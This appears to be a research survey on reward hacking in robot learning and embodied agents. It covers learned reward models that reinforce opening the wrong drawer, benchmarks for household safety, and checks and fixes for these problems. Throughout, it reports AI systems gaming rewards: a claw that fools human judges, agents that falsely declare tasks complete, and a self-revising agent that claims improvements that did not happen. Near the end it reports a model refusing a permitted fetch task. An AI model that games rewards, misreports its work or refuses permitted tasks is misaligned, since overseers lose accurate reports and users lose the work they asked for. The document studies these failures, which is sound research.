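The flipped Lego block in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. Turning the block over earned the arm its reward for height with much less effort than stacking it.

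In the same year, Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the written reward with human judgement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared short video clips of the robot, and a learned model turned their choices into a reward. A simulated claw that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The judges relied on the image as a sign of a grasp, much as Amazon's drones relied on a ground-level lidar reading as a sign of landing. Training rewarded the claw for producing a false sign, whereas the drones encountered theirs by accident.

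Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a general condition for such cases in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. Let $J_{\text{true}}$ be the expected total of the reward the designers really care about, and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ the expected total of the reward they use in training. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include a pair, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

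Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is available, a proxy avoids this only when it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any practical measure of success is therefore hackable, but this means only that such a pair of policies exists. Whether training leads to such a change depends on the robot, the reward and the starting policy. One response to hackability is to treat a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted.

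### Reward models that watch the robot

Writing a reward by hand is laborious, and so is watching thousands of clips. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bare success signal shows whether an attempt worked, but not which actions helped, did nothing or undid earlier progress. Many researchers now use a learned reward model instead. It takes video frames of the robot and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a score for how well the robot did. Robometer and RoboReward are two models trained for this purpose. Other groups prompt a general-purpose vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text.

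A reward model is ordinarily part of the check, because it is used to judge whether the robot did what the instruction required. Once it supplies the training signal, it also becomes the procedure, because the robot is trained to score well on it. Unlike an error in a log, which misleads whoever reads it, an error in the reward can change what the robot does.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an error of this kind, in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

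### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. If the robot fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt is a "wrong-object failure". All other failures form a third group, and in most of them the robot makes little progress with anything.

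A diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements, controls the arm. After learning from demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 attempts in each training run. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight video frames and the instruction, and its estimate of the probability of success became the reward. The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training, but the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

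| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

After training on Robometer, the robot succeeded about 27% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 25% of the time. Both rates rose in all five runs. Wrong-drawer failures also rose slightly in the control, but within the margin of error. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar gap between the two.

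The control makes this better evidence of reward hacking than most stories about strange robot behaviour. Krentsel and colleagues' definition requires that training reinforced the behaviour because of its score, which such stories seldom establish. Here, the same training with an accurate reward left the rate of wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged, so the inaccurate reward must have caused the increase. The robot already opened the wrong drawer in one in seven attempts before this training, which made an existing mistake more common rather than producing a new behaviour, as it did with the Lego block.

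The Robometer paper had already shown this weakness in a competing model, RoboReward, which gives high scores to robots that act on the wrong object, so that training reinforces the mistake. The paper's own training recipe ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

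The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Luo and colleagues ran the policies, with no further training, on a Franka Research 3 facing a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after Robometer training, but only to 10.0% after control training. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control. The size of the 14-point gap in wrong-drawer failures is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, but its direction is fairly secure because each of the three Robometer runs had at least nine such failures in 40 trials and no control run had more than five.

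Whether training with Robometer improved the robot depends on what the robot is for. If only successes count, the robot improved, though less than it would have with an accurate reward. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the robot gained almost nothing, because the rates of opening the right and wrong drawers rose by almost the same amount. Robometer meets Skalse and colleagues' condition even if only successes count. Over eight simulated runs with each reward, the policies trained with Robometer averaged 0.056 higher on Robometer's scale than the control policies, but succeeded 4.5 percentage points less often.

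### Why the usual checks pass

Developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Robometer passes both checks on the drawer task.

The standard measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on 512 attempts by the starting policy, but only 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone.

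The two figures are compatible because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Write S for successes, W for wrong-drawer failures, N for the other failures and F for all failures together. A failure picked at random belongs to W with probability $\lambda$, the share of wrong-drawer failures among all failures, so

$$A_{S,F} = \lambda\,A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{S,N}.$$

The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so $\lambda$ is about 0.17. Robometer easily separates successes from the other 352 failures, with an AUROC of 0.914. Putting the numbers in gives

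$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

Something similar happened in a second study, which started from a policy with some earlier training on learned rewards. Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372 between the two groups), and 13 of the 16 attempts it scored highest had opened the wrong drawer. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

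Researchers still report overall figures like these for reward models and success detectors. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for a new success detector on 268 attempts by one type of robot. Chen mentions that success labels could be used as training rewards but did not test the detector in training. The detector's own training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction, which may help it catch mistakes like choosing the wrong drawer, but the overall AUROC would be high either way.

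The second check passes because wrong-drawer failures mostly replace other failures rather than successes. In the study with the pretrained policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. The robot got better at opening drawers, including the wrong one. Over five runs, 302 attempts that had been other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

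Robometer's fault is in how it connects the instruction to the picture. It does respond to the kind of task, since average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02 when the researchers rescored recorded attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup". But with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin.

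### Which behaviours become more common

A short calculation explains why the wrong drawer gained from training. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward but pays a price for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new policy's attempts differ from the old policy's. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price, so a large $\beta$ means gentle training. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

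$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is one complete attempt. This is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $\pi_\beta$. It contains the same attempts as the starting policy, but each is more or less common according to its reward. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt.

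Now group the attempts by outcome. Let $p_0(c)$ be the share of outcome $c$ before training, $\bar r_c$ its average reward and $\bar r$ the average over all attempts. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the new share is

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\,\frac{1 + \bar r_c/\beta}{1 + \bar r/\beta}.$$

An outcome therefore grows whenever its average reward exceeds the overall average. It does not have to beat success.

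Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. The overall average is low because most attempts were other failures, which must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned exactly its group's average and $\beta$ were 1, successes would grow from 17% to about 23% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while other failures, in which the robot made almost no progress, would shrink from 69% to 58%.

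The same averages imply that further training would take a long time to correct the problem. Wrong-drawer failures start to decline only once the overall average passes 0.61, which would require about 14 successes for every failure of another kind. Until then, the robot opens the wrong drawer more often as its success rate improves.

Real training follows this calculation only roughly, partly because training can create behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's individual attempts in this way and predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2. For some other rewards, the predicted changes were in the right direction but about twice as large as the measured ones.

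Strong optimisation can have a different result, because the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a simpler experiment, the robot could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, and some of the highest-scoring patterns led it to open the wrong drawer. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. With the accurate reward, the same kind of training reached 54 successes. A developer monitoring the success rate would have noticed the fall, so the milder case is harder to detect.

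Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of 20 training runs in this simpler setting, which covered two tasks and two reward models. They did not increase in any of the six drawer runs that used LIV, an older reward model.

### A prediction made before training

The authors made the drawer calculation with Robometer after they had seen the training results, so its agreement with them is weak evidence. They ran a fairer test on a second task, in which the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so a decoy stack usually took the place of a correct stack rather than an idle attempt. The scores of decoy stacks therefore had to be compared with those of correct stacks rather than with those of all attempts.

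Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would make the robot stack the decoy more often. With the two cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged 0.73, and they predicted no increase. They also predicted no increase when training mixed the nearly red decoy with a blue one, because Robometer scored blue stacks so low that stacks from the target's position scored higher on average.

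All three predictions held. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The same reward model trained the robot either to do the task or to do something else, depending on whether two cubes were swapped.

Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that developers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation scenes.
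2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, a small fraction of the 5,040 in one training run. On a physical robot, a person can supply the labels by watching the videos. Its predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's main studies, and seven of the nine were recorded before training.

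The fourth step requires more judgement than its wording suggests. In the swapped arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34. Somebody applying the drawer version of the rule would have compared those two numbers and wrongly predicted trouble. Developers have to know which outcomes their policy trades off against each other, which may be hard to work out for a complicated task. The second step is also limited because the labels cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The check would have caught a robot that opened the wrong drawer, but it would have recorded a success for a robot that learned to open the right drawer by tipping the cabinet forward.

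### Removing credit for the wrong object

Wrong-drawer failures rose at every stage of training, so gentler training would only make the rise smaller. Scoring each attempt under both "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer" and subtracting one score from the other doesn't help either, because Robometer confuses the drawers so badly that the difference ranks wrong-drawer failures above successes.

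The repair that worked changes the pictures that Robometer scores. For each of the eight scored moments in a simulated attempt, the program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the picture again. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer instead of the one named in the instruction, the new pictures show the robot beside a cabinet whose upper drawer has not moved. The average score of wrong-drawer failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successful attempts keep almost all of their score.

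Training on the re-rendered pictures raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost exactly as the accurate reward did. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Re-rendering without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement depends on the reset.

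Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. They assumed that a competent robot would leave everything else alone, but in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by at least that much. Training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering hides whatever the robot did to the rest of the scene, so the robot gets neither credit nor a penalty for disturbing other objects. A robot that opens the middle drawer and knocks a vase off the cabinet would earn full marks, because the program puts the vase back before Robometer scores the picture. Consistent with this, the share of all attempts, including successful ones, in which the robot opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with the simulator's own measurement. The method also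 needs a simulator that can restore every object, so it cannot help a robot that learns directly in a kitchen. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers of reward models add training videos in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. This might also help with physical training, but they did not test it.

The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs for each reward, and one physical task. Full training also started from two drawer policies that succeeded only 17% and 23% of the time in simulation. The calculation suggests that training favors wrong-object failures most when a policy often fails completely, so the effect might be weaker in a robot that starts out competent.

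### False success and missing signal

A reward model can also fail by giving too little reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from reward hacking by comparing true success with perceived success, which is the reward model's estimate of progress. High perceived success and low true success indicate reward hacking. When both are low, the paper calls the failure signal-limited: the reward model usually detects that the robot has not succeeded, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

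SOLE-R1, the researchers' own reward model, writes out its reasoning about what has changed in the video before it gives a progress score. In a demanding test, robots started with random actions and trained on 40 tasks with no other source of reward. They reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini 3 Pro, the last two being general-purpose models from 2025. Robots trained with Robometer or RoboReward almost never succeeded outside one group of simulated tasks, although this is weak evidence about fine-tuning a robot that already has some skill.

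The general-purpose models failed mainly through reward hacking. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and found that false detections of success made up 42% of GPT-5's errors and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but only 9% of SOLE-R1's. In some of these cases, the reward model mistook a blocked view of an object for a lift, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. Policies learned to arrange the camera or the objects to cause these mistakes. The claw in 2017 misled human judges in the same way. GPT-6 Astra made a similar error about its own work when it mistook an overlap in a camera view for a hung mug.

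SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as a first contact or the release of a latch. Its failures were more often signal-limited, which is probably safer because the robot learns nothing instead of learning to fake success. Removing realistic unsuccessful attempts from the training data substantially increased reward hacking, while removing the written reasoning made signal-limited failures more common.

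Suppressing false successes can easily go too far. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, first trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a general-purpose model as the judge. The judge often declared success as soon as the robot picked the nut up. Predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. They then had a second model rewrite the judge's instructions, keeping a new version only if it did better on a few demonstrations of the task according to

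$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}.$$

The first term is the share of unfinished moments that the judge correctly rejects, and the second is the share of real successes that it accepts. Because the second term has a small weight, the score penalizes false successes much more than missed ones. But a judge that always answers "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01 and gives the robot nothing to learn from. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered once it reached instructions that produced such a judge, so they ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

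The drawer robot does not fit neatly into Schroeder and colleagues' scheme. Its perceived and true success rose together, and a plot of averages for each task would show a moderately successful robot and a judge that somewhat overestimated its success. To find the problem, someone has to examine the failures. SOLE-R1 might do better on the drawer task, since it reliably distinguished the right objects from the wrong ones in a test on recorded attempts, but Luo and colleagues did not include it in their experiments.

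### When rewording the instruction changes the score

Robometer gave too little weight to a word that mattered, but reward models can also change their scores when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the instructions for recordings of real robots. A panel of three models removed any paraphrase that seemed to change the meaning, leaving 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrases. A comparison with human judgements on a sample suggested that the panel missed very few paraphrases that changed the meaning. The reward models then scored each recording from 1 to 5 against every paraphrase of its instruction. In one example, a model gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

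The main measure is the share of recordings that receive both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5), depending on the paraphrase. This share was 30% for GPT-5.1 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when the paraphrases changed a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither were models that reasoned before answering. The two RoboReward models were more consistent on these paraphrases than every general-purpose model, at 9% and 11%, although many of the general-purpose models are much larger.

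A training run normally uses one fixed wording, so the robot would not receive contradictory scores for the same behaviour. But the reward may then depend on wording that nobody thought about. Jeung and colleagues tested the practical effect by having each model pick the best of 20 recordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error in their scores, but Sonnet gave contradictory scores for 16% of recordings and Flash-Lite for 61%. Sonnet's choices had a true average score of 3.98, while Flash-Lite's averaged 3.22, barely above the 3.16 of a random choice. Across 11 models, those with steadier scores generally chose better, but this is a correlation, and they may be better judges for other reasons. The experiment also involved no training, so it does not establish that robots learn worse from an unsteady reward.

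RoboReward did well in this paraphrasing test, but robots trained with it still learned to open the wrong drawer. Both can happen because a reward model whose score didn't depend on the instruction at all would also score every paraphrase the same. Consistency across paraphrases is useful only if the score also changes when the goal changes. Replacing "middle" with "top" in the instruction while keeping the video the same is an easy way to test this.

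## Robots that carry out instructions in ordinary language

Reward models use an instruction to score what a robot has done. A language model can use one to choose what the robot does next, so people can give the robot a new job without training it first. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement used by companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind. A large language model plans the steps, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into gripper positions and joint angles.

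A planner given the instruction "put the mug in the microwave" also receives a camera picture and a catalogue of actions. In *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026), the catalogue includes walking, opening, grabbing, putting one object in another and stopping, and the planner must choose one action at a time. A controller carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner chooses again. Other planners write the whole sequence of actions at the start and get no later pictures.

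A person or a program must also decide when the job is done. In a simulator, a program usually compares the state of the room with a goal condition, such as "the mug is inside the microwave". A home has no such program, so the job ends when the planner chooses to stop or a person is satisfied. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* prompts the planner to treat the success criterion as the authoritative goal and the task's name as only a title. This makes runs easy to score, but the goal then excludes anything the criterion leaves out.

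These planners have usually not been trained on the goal condition. When one completes its list of steps but doesn't achieve their purpose, it has normally followed an incomplete rule rather than searched for a loophole.

### Constraints that nobody mentioned

Someone asks a robot to put a cloth in the drawer, but the cloth is dirty. Most people would wash it first, though the instruction doesn't mention washing. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynAfford, a benchmark built around such cases. In about half of its simulated household tasks, something is wrong with an object the robot needs: the microwave is occupied, a pan has been used, or the cloth is dirty. The instruction stays the same, but the goal condition includes what common sense would add, so the cloth has to be clean and in the drawer.

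CAPEAM, the best of the five existing planners the researchers tested, succeeded in only 6% of the tasks with such a problem in rooms it had not seen before. They then added a module that pauses before an action, uses a vision model to check whether the object is usable, and inserts a wait or a cleaning step if it isn't. Success rose to 28%. A rule-based version that took the true state of each object from the simulator reached 46%.

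Chen, Liang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is recognising the state of objects from pictures. The rise from 28% to 46% supports this, but more than half of the tasks still failed with perfect information, so recognition can't be the whole problem. The module also checks only the kinds of object its designers already knew could cause trouble, using a vision model they had trained on labelled examples. It would not help with a clean but damp cloth unless they had anticipated damp cloths. The planners date from 2021 to 2023, so their low scores are a poor guide to current models.

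### Hazards that appear halfway through

A robot can also discover a problem after starting a task that looks harmless. For example, a robot asked to put an apple on a plate opens the cabinet and finds that the plate is stained. The goal condition requires only that the apple be on the plate, so using the stained plate would still satisfy it.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes 388 risks of this sort in 161 simulated household scenarios. Each safety condition is tied to a step and must be met either before it, such as removing the stains before the apple goes on the plate, or after it, such as turning off a burner after cooking. A run counts as safe only if the robot meets every condition that its actions trigger.

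When given a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely, violating at least one safety condition in almost three out of five of the tasks it completed. The best model on this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 42.5% safely. GPT-4o met 82% of the conditions that applied after a step but only 17% of those that applied before one. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can infer the conditions that apply after a step from its record of past actions, since a burner it turned on has to be turned off. To meet the conditions that apply before a step, it has to detect something in the room.

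In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in 50 longer tasks. In one, the robot has to cook a potato on a burner and then water a plant, and it must turn the burner off within two steps of turning it on. They tested nine agent designs, all using GPT-4. ProgPrompt completed 50% of the tasks safely and 23% unsafely, while KARMA completed 70% safely and 11% unsafely. (The paper's introduction names ProgPrompt as the best performer, but its results table puts KARMA ahead.) CoELA completed only 2% unsafely, but it failed to finish 96% of the tasks, so a count of unsafe completions means little without the number of tasks the agent finished.

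### Judging only how things end up

Suppose the robot puts the apple on the stained plate, notices the stains and then wipes the plate around the apple. The room ends up in the same state as if the robot had wiped the plate first. If the check E depends only on the final state $s_T$, it has to give both runs the same score:

$$s_T = s'_T \;\Rightarrow\; E(s_T) = E(s'_T).$$

A better goal condition cannot fix this as long as the recorded states are identical. One could record more, such as whether the apple has touched a dirty surface, but simulators track only some properties. Yin and colleagues note that the simulator they used has no "wet" state, so checking its final state cannot show whether a robot poured water.

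Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, made an early study of robots that reach the goal in a bad way. One robot hands a person a pair of scissors with the points towards them. Another forces a cabinet door open, which may damage the hinge without leaving any visible trace. They write $S_g$ for all the states that satisfy the instruction and $S_g^*$ for those that also respect common human preferences. The trouble comes from the remainder,

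$$S_g^- = S_g \setminus S_g^*.$$

Rewarding a robot for reaching $S_g$ does not train it to avoid $S_g^-$. If the reward is also worth less the later it arrives, as is usual, training favours the quickest route, and forcing a door may well be quicker than easing it open. A robot that learned to force the door for this reason would be reward hacking. Reward models that judge success from an instruction can have the same gap because language, as Zhang and colleagues note, can leave the physical details of a task underspecified.

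Guan and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose model could catch such behaviour without a list of what to look for. They collected 175 videos covering 51 tasks, most of which showed a person imitating a robot's movements with a grabber tool. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, identified 69% of the undesirable events that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. When the researchers told it which events had actually happened, more than 98% of its criticisms were valid. GPT-4V was evidently fairly good at judging how people like things done, but it often described events that weren't in the video.

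### Agents that declare the job finished

Butter-Bench tested six language models on a real wheeled robot that was supposed to bring someone butter in an office. In one task, the robot had to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter. In one trial, Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and returned the robot to its charging dock six seconds later. The robot had gone to the right place, but nobody had yet picked anything up. The models succeeded in 10% of trials of this task, while human operators controlling the same robot remotely succeeded in only 67%. These figures are rough because there were only five trials per model and three human operators.

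Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured self-declared completion on a larger scale, in simulation. Their benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes in which the agent sees only pictures from its own viewpoint and gets no signal that an action has worked. It must end each episode with a report, such as "success" for a job or "on" for the state of a lamp. The benchmark scores the true state of the room separately from the report:

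- W is 1 if the room satisfies the goal at the end, whatever the agent reports.
- B is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent also submits a correct report.

Among the ten models analysed in detail, GPT-5.4 ended 54% of its episodes with a false report, and Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, ended 70% that way, compared with 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18% for Qwen3.6-27B. Depending on the model, the agent had made no progress at all in 65% to 88% of the episodes where it falsely claimed success. The episodes without progress are non-compliance, like the refinery robot's round with the jammed camera, except that here the agent wrote the false entry itself.

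Some models made the opposite mistake. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never submitted a report in 201 of them. In most of those, it kept moving around until its steps ran out. For this reason, two models with almost the same W (about 40%) differed by nearly 20 points in B.

Chen, Fang and colleagues tested whether an agent reports more accurately when it knows which of its actions failed. They told the agent when an object was too far away or its path was blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate rose by 14 points, and it reported almost all of the extra completions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's false report rate fell by 23 points, but its B rose by less than one point because more of its episodes ran out without any report.

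Better evidence may have to come from outside the agent. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied a software agent that repeatedly revised its own work. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but an independent measure stayed level or fell in 56% of them. A stronger judge that read the agent's full output still accepted many changes that made things worse. The same judge made no such mistakes on a task where the output itself contained the evidence of success. The study was a small pilot without a robot, but it suggests a weight sensor under the butter would be more useful than a better way of interpreting the robot's messages.

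### A hidden purpose in a text-only world

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. In their text-only version, the model receives a grid of characters and picks a move, with no robot, camera or physics. The puzzles are useful because five of the nine have two scores, an observed reward that the agent can collect and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted.

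*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same set of puzzles. In its box puzzle, pushing the box straight down earns an observed reward of 45 but a hidden reward of 35, because the agent can't undo the push. A short detour earns 43 on both. An agent that follows the observed reward therefore gains two points of it but loses eight points of the hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

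The observed and hidden rewards also differed in a puzzle about watering tomatoes, in which the agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one. However, the prompts deliberately left out the goal, so the models had to guess it from the grid. To see how much this mattered, Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its job in a boat race was to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that a reasoning version of the same model scored without being told.

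An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, the reasoning model scored very well because it mistook the off-switch tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the observed reward. In the boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost nothing on the hidden measure. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the gap was absent before training. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the behavior to poor exploration, since the models never tried a lap. The observed reward may have contributed as much, because the reasoning model that did complete laps earned only 24 points, so a model that discovered laps would have gained little by switching to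 them.

### Not knowing, and knowing without acting

A robot that puts an apple on a stained plate may have failed to detect the stain. It may have detected the stain but not connected it with food. Or it may have made that connection and still used the plate, perhaps because it couldn't fit cleaning into a workable plan. Better cameras would help only in the first case.

SafeAgentBench's long tasks can't distinguish between these explanations because they record only whether the task ended safely. VIGIL has a similar limit. As Chen, Fang and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that falsely reports success may have misjudged the room or may be using the report only to end the episode. IS-Bench does more to distinguish between the explanations because Lu and colleagues ran the same tasks with three prompts. One gave a general reminder about safety, another told the model to list the risks before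 planning, and the third supplied the exact safety conditions. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

| Model | General reminder | List the risks first | Conditions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |
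| InternVL3-78B | 71.4 / 32.3 | 52.2 / 28.0 | 72.1 / 42.2 |

Subtracting the second number from the first gives the share of tasks completed unsafely. For GPT-4o, that share fell from 47.5% to 8.8% when it received the conditions, so most of its unsafe completions probably happened because it lacked that information. This explanation fits InternVL3-78B poorly, although Lu and colleagues apply it to current agents in general. InternVL3-78B completed 39.1% of tasks unsafely with the general reminder and 29.8% even with the conditions in its prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether it disregarded the conditions or couldn't work them into its plan.

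A condition such as "the stains are removed" reveals both that there are stains and that they matter, so this comparison can't separate poor perception from poor judgement. Other results suggest that perception accounts for much of the problem. When Lu and colleagues drew boxes around the objects in the pictures, the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro could name in advance rose from 48% to 66%, although the boxes didn't indicate which objects were dangerous. In *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), a system for caregiving robots was given an accurate description of the scene and found between 89% and 95% of the relevant constraints in tasks such as feeding and bathing. One constraint was to control the angle of a knife when a person is nearby.

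However, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately, and reports that many agents perceive a hazard but fail to plan around it. *IMBench* (2026) makes a similar three-way split for physical handling. The models it tested usually identified a task's basic constraints but missed finer ones, such as the angle at which a gripper must meet a box.

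A robot may also violate a constraint even when its plan takes that constraint into account. In the Butter-Bench tests, the language models sometimes steered the robot down stairs until the researchers told them the robot had wheels. After that they avoided stairs, but in one case the robot moved closer to photograph some stairs as a warning, misjudged the distance and drove off the edge.

### Whether a robot should guess

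Someone could object that a robot is less reliable when it guesses at unstated wishes than when it does what it is told. If a person asks the robot to put a cloth in the drawer and later finds it in the washing machine, they can fairly complain, especially if the cloth was a rag for cleaning bicycles.

The IS-Bench results give this objection some support. Asking models to list the risks first lowered task completion by 9.4 points on average. GPT-4o lost 27.5 points and completed no more tasks safely than before, though it completed fewer unsafely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse on both counts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points in safe completion but lost about four in overall completion. Giving models the exact conditions usually worked better, but somebody has to know them in advance. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 inspect each planned step and halt the robot if one seemed unsafe, and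 found no significant gain in safety without damage to planning. Caution can also be mistaken. In Butter-Bench, Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its prompt had explained what sort of robot it was controlling.

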